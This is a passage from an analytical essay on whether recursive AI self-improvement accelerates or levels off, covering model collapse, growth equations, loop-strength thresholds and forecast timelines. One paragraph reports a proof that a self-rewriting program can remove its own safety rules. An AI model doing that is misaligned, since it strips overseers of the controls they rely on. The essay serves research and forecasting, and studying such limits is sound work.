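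Zhang and colleagues likewise settle for approximate trust over a limited number of steps. People can estimate the risk this leaves. If the tests miss a serious flaw in one generation out of a hundred, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one missed flaw in 50 generations is about 40%. If successors inherit the flaws of the systems that tested them, the misses are not independent and the chance is harder to calculate, but it still depends on error rates.

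Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that self-improvement needs a minimum of self-knowledge, which they call the introspection threshold. A system's attempts to improve itself degrade or stall below this threshold. The system must simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes in order to cross it. They find no evidence that current language models can do this fully, partly because the models have no established access to their own weights, the numbers set during training. If the conjecture is right, a system crossing the threshold could serve as a warning sign.

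The threshold would be of little use to forecasters studying a laboratory, though. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system doesn't need the special structure if something outside it supplies its code, but they exclude that case because the system is then not autonomous. A laboratory's staff can give an AI research agent the training code and weights of the model it is working on, so the laboratory could go through many rounds of recursive improvement without any of its models crossing the threshold.

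Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program with the right structure can turn itself into any other program through a series of workable steps, removing its safety rules on the way. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows which programs the system can become but not how likely it is to become any of them. A rule inside code that the system can rewrite is never fully secure, so they want people to enforce the important rules from outside.

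The Löbian obstacle gives limited support to the claim that a self-improving system's behaviour is unpredictable, because it restricts what a system can prove about systems with equally strong axioms. A person or program with stronger axioms could still prove more. The obstacle affects the speed of self-improvement only if the system requires a proof before each change, and the working systems named after the Gödel machine score their changes on tests instead.

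### Chaos, weather and climate

Vinge compared the approach of superhuman intelligence to an avalanche, which a very small disturbance can set off. He wrote that people can still choose the starting conditions but may not know which small change would lead to a good outcome. Chaos is a precise version of this difficulty, in which tiny initial differences grow by roughly the same factor at each step until two nearly identical situations have completely different futures.

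The research group AI Impacts calculates how quickly this makes a game of pinball unpredictable. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the bumper after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, so a self-improving AI would face it too.

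But as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, everyone knows the pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Weather and climate differ in a similar way. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere ruin forecasts of daily weather after about two weeks, but average temperatures over decades depend mainly on other things, such as sunlight and greenhouse gas levels. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

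A short calculation shows how both can be true of the same process. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about 25 steps the sequences no longer resemble each other. Yet for almost any starting value, the long-run average is 0.5, and a third of the numbers are below 0.25. Changing the multiplier from 4 to 3.9 changes the average. In this comparison, the starting value corresponds to today's weather and the multiplier to the level of greenhouse gases.

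Complicated rules can also produce simple large-scale patterns. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some automata, the only way to know the exact future state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these automata.

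Nobody has shown that AI progress is chaotic in this technical sense. In exponential growth, an initial error stays the same in percentage terms. If capability doubles every year and a forecaster overestimates today's level by 10%, the forecast will still be 10% too high in a decade, and every milestone will arrive about seven weeks later than predicted. Errors about the strength of the feedback do accumulate, as the comparison of growth powers in the previous section showed, but they come from not knowing a quantity, and better measurement can reduce them.

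Individual discoveries are more plausibly chaotic. Which laboratory finds a method first, or which of two ideas a researcher tries, may depend on accidents that no forecaster could know about. If progress comes from thousands of such discoveries, the accidents largely cancel out and the overall pace can be steady. They cancel out much less if most progress comes from two or three breakthroughs.

How much small differences affect the behaviour of later systems is disputed. Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy reprints, argued that the world after superintelligence would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each fulfilling some plausible set of values. On that view, most accidents along the way would not change the final state. But a small difference in the values of the most powerful people or systems could still decide which state that is.

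The climate comparison is also less useful for predicting the speed of self-improvement. Past climate averages are a good guide to the future only while the conditions behind them stay the same, and recursive self-improvement changes the conditions because the researchers themselves become more capable. Rising greenhouse gases create a similar problem for climate scientists, but they can use well-tested physics to estimate how much warming to expect. AI forecasters have a few years of data and no comparable theory.

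## Checking the arguments that self-improvement must level off

Several arguments lead to the opposite conclusion, that self-improvement must level off, whatever anyone measures. They draw on information theory, experiments with models trained on their own output, the history of science, and physics. All of them identify real limits, but a forecaster also needs to know whether those limits apply to a given laboratory and how far away they are.

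### What a system can learn from its own output

Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads, then builds a simulator that comes up heads 60% of the time and runs it a million times. The results will settle very close to 60% even if the real coin is fair and the 60 heads were luck, so more simulation can't reveal the error.

The data-processing inequality makes this point exact. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a process M in the world produces data X, and a computer uses only X to produce Y. Then Y can carry no more information about M than X did, that is, I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;X).

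*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) uses this inequality in an impossibility result for language models. Each generation trains on a mixture in which a share α is new data from the world and the rest is the previous generation's output. The paper derives two kinds of decay that occur as α falls to zero. The output becomes less varied, because a finite sample misses rare cases, which are then absent from the next model's training data. The model's representation of the world also drifts, because each round adds a random error and no new data correct it.

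The result depends on four assumptions:

- The model learns by imitating its training data.
- Nobody checks or selects the output before the next model trains on it.
- Every round uses a finite sample, and the resulting errors do not get smaller over time.
- The share of fresh data goes to zero.

Zenil justifies the last assumption by arguing that a truly autonomous system must eventually rely mostly on its own output. But a system can operate without people and still collect data from the world, as a robotic laboratory could by running experiments with nobody present. If the share of fresh data, α, stays constant, the result reverses in the idealised case where each model copies its training mixture perfectly. Each round then multiplies the gap between model and world by 1 − α, so with 10% fresh data only 12% of the gap remains after 20 rounds.

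A later revision of the paper makes more modest claims. In it, Zenil says that a system that imitates itself perfectly stays the same, treats decay as one possible result of finite samples, and accepts that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking outside evidence.

A system can also gain ability without gaining information. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move takes an enormous amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) notes that it far surpassed human players after three days of playing itself.

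One of Zenil's own experiments shows the same effect on a small scale. He took 48 short programs that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones, revealed the first 16 digits, and tested predictions of the next 64. A small neural network trained on the 16 digits got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A search through possible programs, using the same 16 digits, reached 75% once it had enough computation to consider longer programs. The search had a large advantage because the true program was among its candidates.

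In a second experiment, a system started with eight digits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. When it supplied the new digits itself, its accuracy stayed at 54%. When an outside source supplied the true digit at a random position, accuracy rose to 99%, and when the system could choose the position, it reached 100%. In all three cases the system's theory perfectly fitted the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency did not show whether it was learning. However, the outside source gave more help than most checkers do, because it supplied the right answer instead of only accepting or rejecting an attempt.

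Language models show a similar pattern when they revise their own work. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved accuracy less consistently. Almost every new system in their survey therefore uses an outside signal, such as the result of running code or a search.

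### Model collapse

Training on earlier models' output can also make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. The simplest case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean (the centre) and variance (a measure of spread) fully describe it.

1. Draw 100 values from the original curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Draw 100 new values from a curve with that mean and variance, and repeat.

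The calculated variance is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. However, the errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. With 100 values per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is about 36% of the original, and after 1,000 rounds it is less than a ten-thousandth.

The mean also drifts, typically by about a tenth of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in the first round, and nothing returns it to its original value. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, its squared error after 100 rounds equals the original variance.

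*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that for any fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. But with a million values per round instead of 100, the typical variance would take about 700,000 rounds to halve. Rare events disappear much sooner. A one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and a model that only copies frequencies can't produce it again.

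The same team trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. Prediction errors rose, but only slightly when the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. In an earlier version of this experiment, errors levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's even without original data, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*.

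In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what difference it makes to keep the old data. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the team added the output to the original data. Models still got worse when the team enlarged a purely synthetic dataset to the same size, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the difference. The benefit was less clear for image models. Even when the team kept the original photographs of faces, errors rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

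A simple linear model explains the difference. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds produce 100 times as much as one. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on) never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. With purely synthetic datasets that grow each round, the added error shrinks only as 1/i. The total then has no upper limit but grows slowly, reaching about 5 times the first round's error after 100 rounds and 10 times after 10,000.

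Avoiding runaway error does not guarantee progress. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a stronger result, summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026). In some settings, synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, even when it makes up as little as 0.1% of the total.

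These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One team counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while another cited it as evidence against collapse because the error had a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare material seriously but consider the catastrophic versions of collapse unlikely, since those mostly depend on developers deleting all earlier data.

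Filtering the synthetic data also changes the result. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The images degenerated without a filter, but when an outside verifier rejected poor ones, they became sharp enough to look comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

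The verifier gave only yes-or-no answers, but those answers contained information that the model lacked. Yi and colleagues proved for linear models that this process eventually brings the model's estimates in line with those built into the verifier. A stricter verifier changes the speed of this process but not its end point. If the verifier is slightly wrong, early gains level off and may reverse, because the model eventually learns the verifier's errors. An outside check can therefore prevent collapse and still limit how much the model improves.

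### Chollet's argument from environment and history

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his view, intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so it cannot increase inside a brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing to learn from. He argues that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so its surroundings would soon hold back a better brain.

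*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of technology. This distinction is a good reason to doubt that a program could become arbitrarily capable by thinking in isolation. It is a weaker objection to self-improvement by a whole laboratory, which already includes tools, records and experiments and can improve all of them.

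Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, agreed that a mind needs experience to solve any particular problem, but argued that it may not need decades of it. He also rejected Chollet's inference from the fact that the cleverest people do not take over the world. Human brains are all roughly the same size and design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different system could do.

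Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is trivial and implies nothing useful about the limits of AI. In the real world, a thousand heads in a row is an excellent reason to expect another, because the coin is probably biased. It would be no reason if every sequence of flips were equally likely, but a system only has to do well on the kinds of problems that the real world contains.

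The historical part of the argument is harder to dismiss. Chollet wrote that physics made about as much progress from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, and that medicine has advanced at a steady rate for decades. Science employed far more people by the end of the century, and each needed longer training. On this reading, exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress.

Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science but blamed scientific institutions for it. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. Linear and exponential descriptions can fit the same history. If something doubles every 20 years, its size grows exponentially while the number of doublings rises in a straight line. Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so whether it counts as linear depends on the scale used.

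Progress does not have to slow down even if every discovery is harder than the last. Suppose each step takes twice as much work as the one before. A fixed workforce would take twice as long each time, while a workforce that doubled with every step would keep a steady pace. If the workforce tripled with every step, each step would take two thirds as long as the one before. In the past, the number of scientists depended mainly on population, education and funding. AI research could be different, because a discovery may directly increase how much research AI systems can do.

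Chollet expected other parts of the process to become bottlenecks, and Yudkowsky partly agreed, though neither had measurements. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

### Having a ceiling and being close to it

Chollet also claimed that an AI, like a single person, could not build something greater than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar idea in the 1940s. According to Zhang and colleagues, he thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could only make simpler machines, but that those above it could make machines more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive". His example of growing complexity was living things. His argument removes this supposed limit, but because he never defined the critical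 level precisely, it doesn't show that any AI system has passed that level.

Other ceilings are certain and close. If a program already does useful work at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, no rewrite can more than double the work the chip does per second. Sorting a list is even closer to its limit. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann invented in 1945, needs at most 19 million, so even a superintelligence could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by less than 3%.

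These limits apply only to a particular method of doing a job. If a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, runs at half the chip's maximum speed, using the chip better can at most double its speed. But the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. Likewise, the 700-fold saving in the computation needed to match GPT-2 is far more than anyone could have gained by making the original training code run at full speed. Nobody knows the minimum computation needed to train a model of a given ability, or therefore how much more can be saved.

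Yudkowsky accepts that growth has ultimate physical limits, because no mind can expand faster than light or keep growing once it runs out of atoms and usable energy. He calls it a fallacy to conclude that the growth is therefore harmless, since a supernova's heat is also finite and a fireproof suit still wouldn't protect anyone from it.

How much a ceiling matters depends on how far away it is. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, a ceiling at twice today's level is six months away. A ceiling a thousand times higher than today's level is about five years away, and one a million times higher is about ten. Underestimating the ceiling by a factor of a thousand would make the predicted date of reaching it only about five years too early, or less if growth were speeding up. But by the end of those years, the world would have to deal with a system a thousand times more capable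 on that measure than the estimate allowed.

### Which premises hold at today's laboratories

AI laboratories do not train their models in the sealed loop that Zenil's theorem describes. Their datasets have grown. Successive models in Meta's Llama series trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion fragments of text. Developers also commonly filter synthetic data before using it. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can see only what the leading companies publish, so the exact mixture of training data is unknown. Even if the share of synthetic data were large, Zenil's result would not apply as long as an independent source kept correcting the models.

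Laboratories have several such sources. A proof checker adds no facts about the physical world, but it reliably rejects false steps. Running a program shows whether it works and how fast it is. An experiment can produce new knowledge, such as whether a new training method works on a larger model. Users report real failures, although they may also reward answers that merely please them.

Getting information from the outside world doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each attempt provides about 0.01 bits on average. That is workable when a test takes a second, but not when each attempt requires a training run lasting weeks. Improvement could therefore slow down where success is rare and tests are slow, even with a perfect evaluator.

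The premise that the evaluator is imperfect also holds for much of AI research. No proof checker can determine which question is worth studying, and a model that learns from another model's judgments can pick up the other model's mistakes. Zenil tested 26 versions of language models on predicting simple sequences of digits. Their deviations from a reference predictor were more similar within a model family (correlation 0.47) than between families (0.29). The result is exploratory and the task was artificial, but it suggests that a model may overlook errors made by other models in its family.

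Yi and colleagues' ceiling applies most directly to a verifier that never changes. A laboratory can move the ceiling by replacing its tests as models improve, but the new tests also need some independent check. If models wrote the tasks, the answers and the tests, with nothing outside to correct them, the laboratory would be much closer to the closed loop in which Zenil's system stopped learning.

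## Modelling the feedback loop and finding its threshold

Better AI speeds up research, but harder problems slow it down. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. We can compare them exactly with a short calculation that starts from an equation economists already used for ordinary technology.

### Research without AI

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. To apply it to AI, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the number of researchers:

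dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which efficiency rises, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to L^0.6 divided by A^0.5. With a fixed number of researchers, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate. The field would then need about three times as many researchers to restore the original rate.

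Growth stays steady only if the two effects cancel, which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio, the return to research, is 1.2, so efficiency grows by 12% a year when the workforce grows by 10%.

### Adding AI to the workforce

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest version, a laboratory that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many equally able AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* substitutes A for L and derives a rate of discovery proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

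In the example, the new exponent is 1.1. Doubling efficiency multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Since that is more than double, the percentage growth rate of efficiency also rises, by about 7%.

The exponent is the total elasticity, E, which is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery that follows a one percent rise in efficiency, counting all feedback routes. If E is below 1, percentage growth slows as efficiency rises. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If E is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating without more people or chips.

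Cunningham and colleagues derive a general version that also covers laboratories where people still do part of the work. They combine people, AI and computing for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, which takes the place of L. Two responses connect efficiency to effort. Call u the percentage rise in AI capability that follows a one percent rise in efficiency, and v the percentage rise in research effort that follows a one percent rise in capability. Then:

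E = (1 − β) + λ × u × v

The term 1 − β is the direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones. The other term is the indirect effect through AI. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and more effort leads to better methods. The responses multiply because each acts on the result of the one before.

With full automation in the simple example, u × v is 1 and E is 1.1. If people still do so much of the work that u × v is only 0.5, E drops to 0.8. Progress then slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips, even though AI is making a real contribution.

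### The same condition as a product

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides of the condition E > 1 leaves λ × u × v > β. Dividing by β gives:

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

The left side is the loop strength. It is useful because analysts can estimate λ/β, the return to research, from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. This estimate works only while growth is roughly steady, so it becomes less reliable when progress starts to accelerate.

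Loop strength and E always fall on the same side of 1, but usually at different distances from it. The exact relation is E − 1 = β × (loop strength − 1). A loop strength of 1.2 gives an E of 1.1 when β is 0.5, but only 1.05 when β is 0.25.

The unit for capability does not affect either number. If someone replaces a capability score with its square, u doubles and v halves, so their product stays the same. This is useful because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

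Much of the debate uses a number called r, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson popularised in a 2025 paper. It is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write it as r = λα/β, where α is the percentage rise in research effort from a one percent rise in thinking work. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as twice as many AI researchers. Software and AI labour therefore rise together, so u × v equals α, and r is the loop strength after full automation with fixed compute.

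Ord uses r for the exponent E, while Eth and Davidson use it for a different quantity, which can cause serious misreadings. If the first doubling takes six months, an r of 1.2 in Ord's sense implies infinite efficiency after about four years. In Eth and Davidson's sense, it implies infinite efficiency after seven and a half years if β is 0.5, and almost fifteen if β is 0.25.

### Forecasting a loop with no randomness in it

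Those times follow from the ratio between successive doublings. Once efficiency has doubled, discovery runs 2^E times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last one. With E at 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the infinite series of doublings takes 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, in total.

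| E | Second doubling | Ten doublings, about 1,000-fold | Infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.2 months | 70 months | Never |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 60 months | Never |
| 1.1 | 5.6 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 1.3 | 4.9 months | 28 months | 32 months |

Everything in the table follows from E and the length of the first doubling, but a forecaster with good data could easily put a laboratory in the wrong row. After a year of observation, the only difference between E = 0.95 and E = 1.1 is less than three weeks in the length of the second doubling. A 10% error in measuring efficiency shifts the apparent date of a doubling by more than that.

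Forecasting is hardest near the threshold, so a strong loop would be easier to forecast than a weak one, though more alarming. If E is known only to lie between 1.05 and 1.15, the model could diverge in anywhere from 5 to 15 years. With the same margin of error around 1.5, the range is 19 to 22 months.

The middle column is more encouraging for planners. A thousandfold gain takes 70 months at E = 0.95, where progress is slowing, and 45 months at E = 1.1, where it is running away. Knowing which case applies would still help, but these estimates are only about two years apart, whereas the two cases give completely different predictions of whether and when the gain becomes infinite.

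### Improvement in steps

The rule assumes that each gain feeds back immediately. But a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new model before the model can help with research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot become infinite in finite time.

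Suppose that capability starts at 1 and rises at a rate equal to its own square. With continuous feedback, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the laboratory instead adds the square of current capability once per generation, the sequence begins 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Capability then stays finite at every generation, but it still exceeds 3 million after five.

Capability can diverge in finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. The total is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model of ever faster chips, but it grows without limit if generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. When the total is finite, a gain of one point per generation is enough for capability to pass every finite level within that time.

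Even continuous feedback can make capability grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If capability A rises at a rate of A × log A, it grows as a double exponential. From a starting value of 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time and more than a million after three. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, although a little duplicated work would be enough to prevent it.

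The length of each development cycle also limits how fast a small advantage can grow. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares the spread of improvements to reproduction. If a gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next cycle, the process amplifies itself. With two cycles a year, the advantage grows by at most 44% a year, however many chips or staff the laboratory adds. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would raise that limit.

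### Inputs that cannot replace one another

So far, the responses u and v have been constant. In a real laboratory they change as some inputs become plentiful while others stay scarce. The standard example of a scarce input is experimental compute.

If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, AI that doubles the speed of thinking makes the project 1.33 times as fast. Tenfold faster thinking makes it 1.8 times as fast, and even instant thinking would only double its speed. Each further one percent gain in thinking speed speeds up the project less, because thinking takes up a smaller share of the total time. A feedback loop that starts with a strength of 1.5 drops to exactly 1 when thinking is twice as fast, and to less than 0.3 when it is ten times as fast.

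Davidson and Houlden assume that thinking can partly replace experiments at any scale. In their formula, with α = 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times as much research effort on the same chips, and a million times as much thinking gives a thousand times as much effort. That may be reasonable if cleverer researchers can design smaller experiments or learn more from each result, but it fails if a new method has to be tested at full size. Much of the disagreement about explosive progress is over how far thinking can replace experiments, which we can't determine from the formulas.

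Training compute can also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a new method might bring no benefit until the laboratory had a larger computer. A burst of AI inventions on a fixed stock of chips would then raise capability only up to a point, and the rest of the benefit would come only with more hardware.

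Adding researchers may also stop speeding up discovery. In Jones's equation, doubling the workforce always multiplies the rate of discovery by the same factor, so a large enough team could make any advance in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

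Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise this limit. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual threshold applies. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, progress still explodes, but later. If the tools improve just enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

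AI researchers might do better than people here, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI is likely to speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

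Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, of which 90 go to a part that AI can improve and 10 to a part that it can't. AI halves the compute needed for the improvable part in six months, and each further halving takes a third less time than the one before. The total falls from 100 units to 55, then to 32.5, about 21 and about 16. Overall efficiency grows by about 10% a month at first and by almost 19% a month during the fourth halving, which ends after a little more than 14 months. Growth then slows, even though AI keeps improving its part faster and faster. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the other part still takes 10 units.

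An observer in the fourteenth month would have four periods of evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. The overall figures would not show that it was about to end, but the breakdown of costs would, because the part that AI could not improve had grown from a tenth of the total to almost two thirds. The acceleration could restart if AI learned to improve that part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

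A related problem is that the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. A model might improve rapidly at finding efficient algorithms but much more slowly at running a business or judging a legal dispute. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without broad capability or the economy accelerating. Broad capability would accelerate too only if efficiency gains kept carrying over to other work at a high enough rate as they accumulated.

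Ord makes a similar point about computing power. Even with unlimited effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), current training methods might not produce good performance on tasks with no clear way to score an answer. But the division between narrow and broad skills is not clean, and an AI that was good only at algorithms might discover an algorithm that learned other skills easily.

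### How a runaway phase can begin and end

Burtsev models a loop that becomes stronger as AI improves and then weakens as useful ideas run out. The reproduction number R in this model compares the feedback from an improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the gain in later research productivity if nothing is lost, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder. When Burtsev's measure of research ability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R is the same quantity as loop strength.

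Doubling the baseline rate of research speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged in the basic model, because it scales the feedback and the difficulty equally. A well-funded laboratory can therefore advance quickly with R below the threshold of 1, while a slower one has already passed it. When R is just above 1, gains amplify so slowly that the change is hard to tell from ordinary acceleration.

The finite-frontier result concerns a research approach that can raise ability only up to a limit, X. Burtsev assumes that research productivity falls to zero as ability x approaches X, and that σ equals a constant divided by the remaining distance, X − x. Halving the distance doubles σ, so σ grows without bound as x approaches X. As long as the feedback has an upper bound, R must fall below 1 before ability reaches X.

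A runaway phase can also start partway through. Burtsev sets today's ability at 0 and the frontier at 1, and assumes the surviving share χ rises from a half towards 1 as AI improves. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 when ability reaches about 0.11, peaks near 1.06, and drops back below 1 when ability reaches about 0.30. The acceleration ends by itself less than a third of the way to the frontier, but the laboratory keeps the lead it has gained.

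Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 and calculates how long each takes to arrive:

| Feedback a | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 years |
| 0.5, never above the threshold | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 years |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 years |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Under 6 months |

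The table is useful for comparing rows, not for forecasting dates. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, whereas Clark and *AI 2027* give 2028 for similar milestones, and no data determine the values of a. Feedback that never crosses the threshold still brings superintelligence 22 years closer. Stronger feedback shortens the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence far more than it shortens the wait for human-level AI, so the date of human-level AI would be a poor guide to how soon superintelligence would follow.

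The frontier X is specific to one research approach, and a new kind of model could move it outwards. R would then jump, and another runaway phase might begin. Burtsev's model therefore allows a series of bursts separated by slower periods. The timing of the bursts depends on breakthroughs that the equations do not predict.

### Loops through other laboratories and the economy

Laboratories also learn from one another through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose each of two laboratories turns its own gain into a further gain 0.8 times as large, and 0.3 of each gain reaches the other laboratory. Each laboratory would be below the threshold on its own, but if both start with a gain of 1 and learn from each other, each has a gain of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 in the next round, so the gains grow.

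In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, three laboratories that share a lot get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, even with a fifth less research effort than normal, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years. Data from one company might therefore not reveal a feedback loop that operates across the industry.

More capable AI also contributes to the loop by earning more revenue, which buys chips and data for better AI. This can happen within a single company, long before AI visibly affects the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic routes to the loop strength, so a loop with a strength of 0.7 through algorithms can still support acceleration if the economic routes contribute more than 0.3. The chips then no longer count as an outside input, because AI revenue pays for them.

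*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological and economic routes in a model of several linked research sectors. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The 5% matters because advances in one sector make research in the others more productive. Economic loops are likely to be slower than software loops, though, because factories and power stations take time to build.

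### How big and fast a software explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden leave out the economic loop and ask how much AI could improve through software alone. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in thinking work. The company then keeps its computing power fixed and never pauses for people to catch up or check for safety.

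They draw four quantities at random from ranges that they consider plausible:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The return r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Doubling the thinking work multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p is between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches its limits.

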